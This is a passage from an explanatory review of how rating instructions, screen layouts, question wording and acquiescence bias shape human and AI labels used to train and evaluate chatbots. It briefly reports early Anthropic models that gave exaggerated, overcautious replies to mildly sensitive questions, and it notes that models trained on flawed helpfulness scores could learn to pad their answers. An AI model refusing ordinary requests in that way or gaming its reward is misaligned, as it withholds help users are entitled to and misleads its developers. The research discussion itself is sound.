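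The single screen produced the lowest rate of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked the first box that seemed right and moved on, a form of satisficing, whereas a separate screen makes them consider each label. The experiment did not test this explanation. It may not hold generally either, since the researchers describe an earlier experiment in which a single screen produced more offensive-language labels than two screens did. (The effect of the order of questions comes up again with response scales.)

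The researchers then trained BERT models, a standard type of text classifier at the time, separately on the answers from each layout. They tested the models on a set that mixed answers from all five layouts. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen answers had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, which is the average of its success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets. The others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

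The models differed more clearly in their predictions than in their accuracy. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On offensive language, the four models trained on the other layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90 but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a loss of two or three points and missed how many tweets the models classified differently.

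Each model did no better on test answers from its own layout than on answers from the others, which suggests that the models did not learn a separate standard from each layout. With only three raters per tweet, much of the variation in individual labels was probably noise.

### Layout effects in AI raters

AI raters' answers depend on the layout too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models. They kept the definitions and basic instructions fixed, but varied whether the model judged both labels together, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each of the 12 resulting designs.

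When a model repeated the same design, its labels hardly changed, with a median agreement of 0.91 (again, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Between designs, median agreement fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. For offensive language, the usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets is 1.5 percentage points either way. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation due to runs, designs and models, the margin grew to 12.8 points.

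Tests on people did not predict what the models would do. Judging both labels together lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points among the human raters and raised it by 2.7 points among the AI raters. Batching raised the rate of hate-speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Developers might ask for confidence to find unreliable labels, but asking for it raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points. The models' stated confidence matched their own answers under other designs much better than human judgments.

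Among designs that did not ask for confidence, the AI raters' results varied 1.4 times as much as the human results for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The designs weren't identical for people and models, so these ratios are rough. Reiter and colleagues did not test different wordings of the definitions, which could add further variation, and did not train other models on the labels.

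### Definitions, examples and priority rules

The guidelines around a question can change answers more than the question does. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small experiment in which 60 people, randomly assigned to three groups, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group received the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

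| Group | Average agreement between raters | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines increased agreement, but changing the question and adding a short definition did not. People in the control group also tended to disagree with each other about the same posts that divided the descriptive group, which suggests that the control group relied on their own opinions. A developer who writes "meets the criteria" but supplies only a sentence of criteria may therefore be collecting people's opinions without knowing it.

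Röttger and colleagues recommend that developers choose openly between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. In Coyne's terms, descriptive labelling treats raters as evidence of what people believe, and prescriptive labelling treats them as an extension of the developer. This distinction is separate from the one between facts and rules. For example, the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" is prescriptive, but Balagopalan and colleagues would class it as factual, because raters don't decide whether the post breaks a content policy.

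High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they warn that raters can agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way. If the guidelines in the wedding example defined an insult as "any negative statement about a person", raters would agree strongly that the toast breaks the policy, but the same definition would also make an honest book review a violation.

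Changing a label's definition changes which replies it covers, and two definitions can overlap. The guidelines for human raters in *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for chatbots in 12 South Asian languages, offer the labels "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous". "Safe" includes a clear and appropriate refusal to engage with unsafe content, while "refusal" covers replies that clearly decline without adding anything unsafe. A polite refusal to describe violent methods fits both, so the share of replies labelled "safe" depends partly on which definition raters remember. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a more careful format, in which each label comes with a definition, the principles behind it, a list of behaviour that violates it and a list of behaviour that is allowed. An entry in the last list, such as "affectionate teasing that the user asked for", would settle how to label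 the wedding toast.

Examples can narrow a task to whatever the examples have in common. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which paid workers had written test questions after reading instructions with a few sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions followed one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every sample began with a form of "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although they could also have used "for how much time". When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any samples, the dominant pattern was much rarer.

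The narrowing also affected models. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, the smaller models scored about 25% lower on questions without it, and the larger ones about 8% lower. The workers in this study were writing questions, which developers still pay people to do, rather than rating responses. Examples could plausibly affect ratings in a similar way, though the study did not test this. If every sample insult in a guideline contains a swear word, raters may look for swear words and miss the parking meter insult.

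Priority rules settle what raters should do when two standards conflict. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project that trains models on human feedback about text and images, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can therefore earn full marks for helpfulness. Without such a rule, some raters would mark the answer down for its danger and others would not, a problem Coyne calls fragmentation.

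Guidelines written for people also help AI raters. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that adding the original human guidelines to a minimal prompt substantially improved the labels from every model on every dataset tested. Flaws in the guidelines may also carry over to AI raters.

### Intended and unintended steering

All of these devices steer answers, often deliberately. Steering is intended when the developer has chosen a policy and the instructions move answers towards it, and unintended when the instructions move answers in a direction that nobody chose. The size of the shift does not show whether it was intended. Detailed guidelines raised agreement on hate speech by some 20 points, a far larger effect than any of the layout changes had, but a company that wants its own policy applied would count this as success. The layouts that Kern and colleagues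 compared moved the rate of offensive-language labels by up to 7 points, and this shift was unintended, since policies on offensive language do not cover screen layout.

A single set of guidelines can steer raters in both intended and unintended ways. The instruction in *Safe RLHF-V* to ignore safety is intended steering, because it keeps judgments of helpfulness and safety separate. The same guidelines give a helpfulness score of 0 to responses that lack depth and detailed content. This rule is presumably meant for empty refusals, but a rater who applied it literally would also give 0 to a correct one-line answer to a simple question. A model trained on such scores could learn to pad its answers.

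Anthropic saw an unintended effect of this kind in early work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many of the company's models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness, which they considered an intuitive result of how they had collected the data. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of prompts about helpfulness. Both the collection procedure and the mix of data contributed to the problem, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

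A developer can often tell intended from unintended steering by writing the shift in ratings down as a policy and checking whether a company could defend it. A company could defend "Raters should ignore danger when they score helpfulness", but not "Raters should call fewer tweets offensive when both questions share a screen".

### Where the instructions run out

No guideline covers every case, so raters fill the gaps with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues mention guidelines for Facebook's moderators that ran to 300 pages, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "discretion", by analogy with judicial discretion, and propose ways to measure it.

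They sort pairs of responses into three groups, according to which response a set of written principles favours. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different responses. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either. For example, if one version of the wedding toast were funnier and the other kinder, "be helpful" would conflict with "avoid insults", and the rater would have to decide which matters more.

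Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from an earlier public-input project to two sets of preference data, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the response pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human raters still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Reward models trained on the Anthropic choices went against the consensus in about 22% of such pairs, so they learned much of the raters' pattern.

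The 28.9% is best read as the gap between what Anthropic's raters chose and what GPT-4o took a later set of 21 principles to imply. "Arbitrary" is too strong a word for that gap. The raters had not worked from these principles, so they can hardly be faulted for departing from them, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) goes too far in describing such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. A single marginally relevant principle is also enough to create a consensus if the other 20 don't bear on the choice. And GPT-4o's reading of a principle such as "reject cruelty" may differ from a rater's, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

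Their analysis of conflicts is more informative because it reveals priority rules that nobody wrote. For each pair of principles, they counted how often raters sided with one over the other, then fitted a weight to each principle using the same kind of formula that turns comparisons into rewards. In the Anthropic data, which came from the harm-avoidance part of the project, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, though no principle won every time.

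In the Peking data, too, the ranking of principles depends on the question. Raters recorded which response they preferred overall and, separately, which was more helpful and which was safer. Compared with the ranking implied by the overall preferences, the ranking implied by the helpfulness answers reversed 26% of the pairs of principles, and the ranking implied by the safety answers reversed 32%. Some difference is expected because the questions name different standards. The overall ranking is an example of the unstated weighting that Coyne finds in any single overall question.

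### Instructions the public cannot read

Readers need to see a company's instructions to judge whether its steering is intended. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selects and instructs raters. They describe training on human feedback as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. It collects and combines people's judgments, as a survey does, and the result determines what a system may produce, as in moderation.

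According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, current practices for collecting human feedback fall short of established survey standards. Among other weaknesses, they find it unclear whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure and which population the raters represent. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the resulting "human preferences" already contain a good deal of company policy. This may be proper for moderation, since a moderator's job is to apply the rules. But rules that reach a model through instructions to raters are hard to find in the finished system, which makes them harder to read and challenge than a content policy.

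D'Alonzo and colleagues rely on published documents, so they can't establish what OpenAI's raters saw. That limit supports their main complaint that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose values a system reflects. Balagopalan and colleagues ask anyone who releases a dataset or model to publish the prompts used to collect its labels and to state whether raters judged facts or violations. An outsider could then at least tell whether a chatbot refuses to write a wedding roast because of a policy or because of how the raters' question was worded.

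## Equivalent wordings and unformed opinions

"Does this reply contain an insult?" and "Does this reply break the rule?" require different judgments, so a rater can say yes to one and no to the other without contradiction. Answers also change between questions that seem to mean the same thing.

Donald Rugg published the best-known example in 1941. One group of Americans answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" Another group answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a later study of the effect, 75% of the first group said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second said it should forbid them. Forbidding a speech means not allowing it, so the two figures should match.

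Many researchers have repeated the experiment, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, list eight repetitions and conclude that the size of the effect, and even its direction, varies between questions and between studies. But Holleman's *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999) combined the forbid/allow experiments since 1940 and found that, on average, people say "no, not forbid" much more often than "yes, allow". A new experiment will therefore probably show a gap in Rugg's direction, but nobody can predict its size.

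Wording can also distort comparisons between groups. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977), Schuman and Presser used national US samples and found that changing a word's tone may alter how strongly answers appear to depend on education. A developer comparing graduates with other raters could therefore reach different conclusions from two versions of the same question.

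### Which wordings are equivalent

A framing effect is a change in answers between wordings that are logically equivalent or nearly so. The standard example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment, in which people imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. The other group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

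The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but even these aren't perfectly equivalent, because "200 will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. A developer could create the same contrast by asking the public either whether they would accept a safety filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests or whether they would accept one that lets 5% through.

Other famous wording experiments change the meaning of the question. Far more Americans support increased spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". "Welfare" suggests particular government programmes, while assistance could include food banks or job training, so a person can favour one and oppose the other. If someone who understands both wordings could answer them differently without contradicting themselves, the experiment may have measured separate opinions about two things.

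Questions about AI that seem equivalent often differ in meaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers check raters' answers with equivalent wordings, but its own examples show how hard these are to write. It offers "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a valid pair, yet a racist joke can be harmful without being dangerous. It also describes "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, but an honest adviser might have to volunteer bad news that an adviser who only avoids deceiving people could leave out.

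### Why people who won't forbid also won't allow

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". On this view, the wording changes what people think about before they answer.

Later experiments suggest that the difference between "forbid" and "allow" answers arises in the last step of answering, when people fit a judgment to the available options. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) reports two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on attitudes to ethnic groups. Holleman found that the two questions measure the same attitude, but that people with similar attitudes express them differently on the two sets of answers.

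To see how this can happen, suppose opinions about the speeches range from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly in favour). "Yes, forbid" sounds drastic, so people say it only if they are below −3. "Yes, allow" sounds like an endorsement, so people say it only if they are above +3. Someone at −1 would answer no to both questions. If Rugg's two groups held the same opinions, and everyone who would forbid the speeches would also decline to allow them, then 54% would forbid them, 25% would allow them, and 21% would do neither.

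Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) tested this explanation in ten experiments and found it incomplete. Answers to "allow" questions also have a less definite meaning than answers to "forbid" questions. For instance, "yes, allow" could mean that someone approves of a speech or merely tolerates it. People who mean different things may therefore give the same answer, which makes "allow" questions a less uniform measure than "forbid" questions.

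Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, analysed how long people took to answer both kinds of question about medical and ethical issues. They suggest that people need more support before agreeing to a ban, and may look for an extra argument to be sure of their position. If so, the wording affects what people recall as well as how they report it, which would support part of Rugg's explanation.

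### Answers without opinions

The threshold model assumes that everyone has an opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted this in 1964, after finding that people who were asked the same political questions at different times gave answers that were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered because they were asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

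Non-attitudes do not automatically create a wording effect. Let s be the share of people with a settled opinion, p the share of those people who answer yes, and g(w) the share of everyone else who answers yes under wording w. Then

Share answering yes = s × p + (1 − s) × g(w)

If s is the share of respondents who have an opinion, and g is the share of the others who choose a given answer under each wording, the gap between the two wordings is (1 − s) × (g(1) − g(2)). If people without an opinion choose at random, g is 0.5 under both wordings and the gap is zero. A gap appears only when many of them follow the same cue, such as the harsh sound of "forbid", and it can't be larger than 1 − s. If non-attitudes alone explained Rugg's result, at least 21% of respondents must have had no opinion about speeches against democracy, or 42% if the wording swayed only half of those without one.

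A different account is that people have too many thoughts on a topic to sum up in one answer. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people hold a mixture of favourable and unfavourable considerations and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. These considerations come to mind at the recall step of the four-step account of answering that *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) applied to attitude questions.

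Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked door without a key. A rater can think of five reasons to answer, such as that the user may be locked out of their own home, and five reasons not to, such as that the user may be a burglar. If the rater goes by the first reason that comes to mind, the chance of favouring an answer is 50%. Now suppose the word "refuse" in the question makes the rater think of users who are turned away, so that each reason to answer becomes twice as likely to come up. The chance rises to 10 in 15, or 67%. For a rater with nine reasons to answer and one not to, the same wording raises the chance only from 90% to 95%.

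The psychologist Paul Slovic made a related argument in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked instead of recalling them. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score. If this happens with chatbot replies, two developers using the same raters could train their models towards different replies because one collects comparisons and the other collects scores.

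These accounts make different predictions about who is affected and what would happen if researchers asked the same people again.

| Account | Whose answer depends on the wording | Same question asked again later |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion (Converse) | People who have not thought about the topic | Answers change almost at random |
| Mixed considerations (Zaller, Slovic) | People with reasons on both sides, including experts | Answers vary, but lean one way if the reasons do |
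| Different thresholds (Holleman) | People with moderate opinions | Answers mostly stay the same |

How a developer should respond depends on which account is true. Answers from people without opinions contain nothing to learn. Someone with mixed considerations who favours a reply 67% of the time has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn, as long as the wording didn't create it. A moderate opinion that produces two noes is real, but a yes-or-no question records it badly.

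### The same reply, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in existing AI feedback. They began with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored 68,371 replies. Kirk and colleagues designed it to cover controversial topics (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same rater had scored. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

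The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could think of no preference that would explain such different scores.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
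- They put four down to faulty measurement, as when a rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message.
- They classed one as a real opinion that had not yet settled.

This classification gives examples of possible causes, but it is weak evidence of how often each one occurs. The researchers judged the cause partly from the type of content, and this is mostly why they found that every inconsistent score on a greeting or similar exchange was a non-attitude. A rater might also have a reason to score a greeting differently in two conversations, for example if the chatbot had just ignored a question.

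Some of the repeated scores may have been given on the same screen rather than at different times. After the first message of a conversation, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model at each turn. In one of the 44 cases, the rater gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which responded to a user's thanks and mentioned tips on investing their money. A reply that specific probably appeared twice on one screen. The rater may then have felt obliged to score the identical texts differently because the screen was built for comparing replies. The difference in scores would then be a fault of the instrument and would be little evidence of whether the rater's opinions last.

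Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, apparently matched on the prompt alone. The 19.9% figure is safer because many of those pairs would contain different replies to the same message, which a rater should score differently if one is better.

### Similar requests, different harm ratings

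The evidence on wording comes from a second dataset, in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked people to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to a user's message, and to rate the harm from 0 to 100. Excluding eight people who failed attention checks left 100 raters, each of whom had judged all 150 messages in random order.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of messages with similar meanings. They judged three of the seven pairs it found to be equivalent. For these three pairs, there were 281 cases in which the same rater had scored both messages in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

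| Topic | First message | Second message | Average harm ratings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Which degrees its senior executives commonly hold | Where its chief executive studied, and what subject | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Software security | How a security researcher would look for an app's weaknesses without exploiting them | Detailed steps for finding an app's weaknesses, for someone studying security testing | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
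| Nuclear reactor | How to override safety controls while ignoring alarms | How to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater rated the first reactor message 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues take such cases as direct evidence that people construct judgments of harm from a message's wording.

None of the three pairs is strictly equivalent. The Goldman Sachs messages ask for different facts and are alike only in being harmless. One software message rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. One reactor message sounds like sabotage, while the other gives the goal as more power, which an engineer might conceivably want. The paper acknowledges that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

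The way Li and colleagues made the messages adds to this doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two of each. Two very similar messages are therefore likely to be versions of the same request, written to differ in harm. A rater who scored them differently may have noticed the intended difference.

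Large individual differences need not add up to a wording effect. In the software pair, 22.2% of raters scored the two messages more than 30 points apart, but the average differed by only 1.1 points because raters moved in both directions. Random error could produce this pattern. If each rating carried an independent error with a standard deviation of about 17 points, around 22% of raters would differ by more than 30 points on two messages they considered equally harmful. The PluriHarms raters were not asked to score the same message twice, so the size of their random error is unknown. Only the reactor pair shows a sizeable shift in one direction, the kind that more data would not remove.

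In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one message to get a higher harm rating. In 7.9% of 392 cases, the rater scored the supposedly milder message more than 15 points higher. Some of these answers are hard to defend, such as giving 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Others are reasonable. For example, the researchers expected a question about objects used for self-injury to seem less harmful when the user said they wanted to avoid the risks, but a rater might worry more about a user who brings up their own safety.

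Inattention is a rival explanation for all of this. Half of the raters finished the study in 65 minutes or less, and it also included 60 questions about their values and personality, so they had well under half a minute for each message. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed the attention checks, and that it varied with the content. The second point is somewhat persuasive. Occasional lapses should affect every pair about equally, and no attentive person would see much harm in the Goldman Sachs pair, so its results suggest that lapses produce large differences about 5% of the time. That would not explain the rates of 22% and 24% on the technical pairs. But a tired rater might skim a technical message and react to the word "alarms", and the resulting rating would look just like a judgment constructed from surface wording.

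A follow-up survey does little to settle the matter because it had only 15 participants. It tested two pairs of PluriHarms messages, and one pair produced a statistically significant shift (p = 0.025). The average shift across the two pairs was 17.7 points, yet only two participants (about 13%) changed any score by 15 points or more. Both figures can be correct only if nearly everyone else moved by just under 15 points.

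### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The most striking result in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of the messages. The measure of inconsistency behind this figure does not compare scores for the same or equivalent messages. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the messages by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

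Inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for that rater's scores on randomly chosen messages

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to everything in the theme, which the researchers treat as a sign of a real preference.

Messages on one theme can differ greatly in danger, so varied scores don't necessarily show that a rater is inconsistent. Suppose two raters score five messages about locks, ranging from how a lock works to how to break into a house silently. One gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. The other gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, a variance of 10. If both raters' scores on random messages have a variance of 1,000, the ratios of lock-message variance to random-message variance are 0.8 and 0.01. By this measure, the first rater is far more inconsistent, despite having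 distinguished the harmless question from the dangerous one.

This may also explain why the supposedly consistent raters were stricter. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases judgments towards permissiveness, but someone who rates nearly everything in a dangerous-sounding theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Filtering by this measure would then remove lenient raters and careful ones along with the careless, and the majority would become stricter.

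The 18.6% figure is difficult to reproduce from the paper's details. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each message and classed it as harmful if most of their scores were above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 messages (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The two counts together make 18.7%, close to the published figure, but only the 17 flips result from removing inconsistent raters.

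Even 11% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline messages, aiming for 64% of them to come from the three middle levels of harm. A small change in who is asked can flip a verdict close to 50. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, so that comparison is needed to show how much inconsistency adds.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not simply screen out unreliable groups. Whether filtering raters in this way improves reward models is, they say, an open question. In the conference listing of their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, they argue only that the assumption of real preferences should be examined systematically. The data support that milder claim better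 than they support the title the full paper appeared under.

### "Should the model refuse?" and "Should it be allowed to answer?"

Developers face a choice like Rugg's when they ask people where a chatbot's limits should be. They can ask whether the chatbot should refuse a request or whether it should be allowed to answer. None of the experiments described here compared these two questions, so what follows is an inference from the forbid/allow results.

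Suppose 100 people consider the request about opening a locked door. Forty think an answer would be dangerous, 45 are happy for the chatbot to answer, and 15 are uneasy but wouldn't go as far as a refusal. Asked "Should the model refuse?", 40 say yes and 60 say no, so a developer who follows the majority lets the model answer. Asked "Should the model be allowed to answer?", 45 say yes and 55 say no, and the same rule makes the model refuse. The 15 people in the middle have decided the policy both times by saying no. (This is the reverse of the better-known tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.)

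The gap could be smaller than Rugg's, or even reversed. "Refuse" may sound less drastic than "forbid", because a user can look elsewhere after a chatbot refuses a request, whereas a government that forbids a speech silences the speaker. Moderate people may then be more willing to agree that a chatbot should refuse. For some requests, people who are unsure could even choose refusal as the cautious option.

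The two questions also differ in meaning. "The model should be allowed to answer" permits an answer but doesn't require one. "The model should not refuse" can mean that refusal isn't required, but most people would probably read it as saying that the model ought to answer. A closer match for "allowed to answer" would be "Should the model be required to refuse?" Neither version includes what many of the 15 may want, such as general advice to call a locksmith.

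A split ballot with several kinds of request could show which explanation applies. If the gap comes from people without opinions, it should be widest for unfamiliar technical requests, such as ones about reactor controls, and should mostly vanish among engineers. If it comes from mixed considerations, engineers who see good reasons on both sides should show it too. If it comes from a difference in thresholds, the people in the middle should still say no to both versions when researchers ask again some weeks later.

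The choice of word may matter even more when people hear arguments before they answer, as they do in some public-input processes. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. When the question was about forbidding these things rather than allowing them, people judged the arguments against their own side more evenly and moved further from their original views. A panel that debates whether to forbid a chatbot to discuss a topic might therefore change its mind more than a panel that hears the same arguments but debates whether to allow it.

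## The tendency to agree with statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" regardless of the statement's content. Someone with this tendency might agree that a chatbot should refuse to explain how to open a lock, but would also have agreed if the statement had been that it should not refuse. More than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010).

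### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for the tendency to agree, each with some evidence. One is that some people are polite by temperament and agree to avoid friction. Another is that respondents who feel they have lower status may defer to the researchers, because a statement in a questionnaire can look like the researchers' own opinion.

The third explanation is low effort. People checking a statement such as "This reply is biased" tend to look first for signs that it is true. A careful person then looks for signs that it is false, but someone who is satisficing stops at the first sign that it is true and agrees.

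These causes may not be equally strong among AI raters and survey respondents. Politeness should matter less on a screen than in a conversation with an interviewer. Deference could matter more, because the company that wrote the statement may also decide whether the rater gets more work. Low effort seems the most likely cause when raters answer many similar items in a row, and it should produce the most agreement on items that are hard to check.

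### Fifty-three questions asked both ways

Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tested how much acquiescence inflates reported belief in rumours, conspiracy theories and political claims. They put 53 questions, many of them from published studies, into six surveys in the United States and China. Each question had an original and a negated version, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". They chose the version at random for each person and question.

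Without acquiescence, about as many people should reject the negated version as agree with the original. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people appeared to hold the belief when asked the original version. The table shows some of the larger gaps in the American surveys.

| Claim | Agreed with the original | Rejected the negated version |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
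| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| Trump refused in the third debate to say whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The largest gap in the rerun rumour and conspiracy questions was 43 points, among Chinese respondents judging whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the rumours were about American politics and so were unfamiliar. This fits the low-effort explanation. The only gap in the opposite direction, 12.5 points, was on a question about the September 11 attacks, and Hill and Roberts suspect they phrased its negation badly.

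Imprecise opposites don't explain the overall pattern. On 35 questions, the two versions differed only by the word "not" and small changes of grammar, and the average effect there was 8.9 points, compared with 7.3 on the rest. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the effect either. (Negated statements are also harder to understand, which is a separate problem.)

Acquiescence also changed how strongly beliefs appeared to depend on ideology. With the original wording, belief in a group of widely reported fake stories was 15 points higher among people whose side the story favoured, but the difference fell to 8 points with the negated wording. Very conservative and very liberal people showed larger gaps between the two versions than people with weaker views. On half of the questions analysed for this purpose, the wording determined whether being very conservative had a statistically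 significant link with the belief.

In an interview for IGCC's *American endorsement of conspiracy theories is smaller than you think*, Hill suggests that strong partisans may be responding expressively, giving the answer that shows support for their side instead of the one they think is correct. The study's figures are consistent with this. For the fake stories, belief differed by about 6 points between the two versions among people whose side the story favoured, but did not differ among people whose side it did not favour. Someone who agrees with any statement should do so in both cases, so part of what the study counts as acquiescence is probably a liking for particular claims.

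The tendency to agree with statements can create apparent links between opinions as well as inflate support for them. A person who agrees with everything scores high on every scale made of statements, so unrelated scales start to correlate. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests of such relationships and finds that acquiescence can badly distort their strength and even reverse their direction. A developer might find that people who think an AI should always obey its user also tend to think it should report its user's crimes, mainly because some people tend to agree with any statement.

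### Correcting the estimate

Hill and Roberts propose a correction that needs only the two versions of the question. Let Y be the share of people who really hold a view and δ (delta) the bias from acquiescence. Then

Share holding the view, according to the original version = Y + δ

Share holding the view, according to the negated version = Y − δ

The average of the two results is Y, and half the difference between them is δ.

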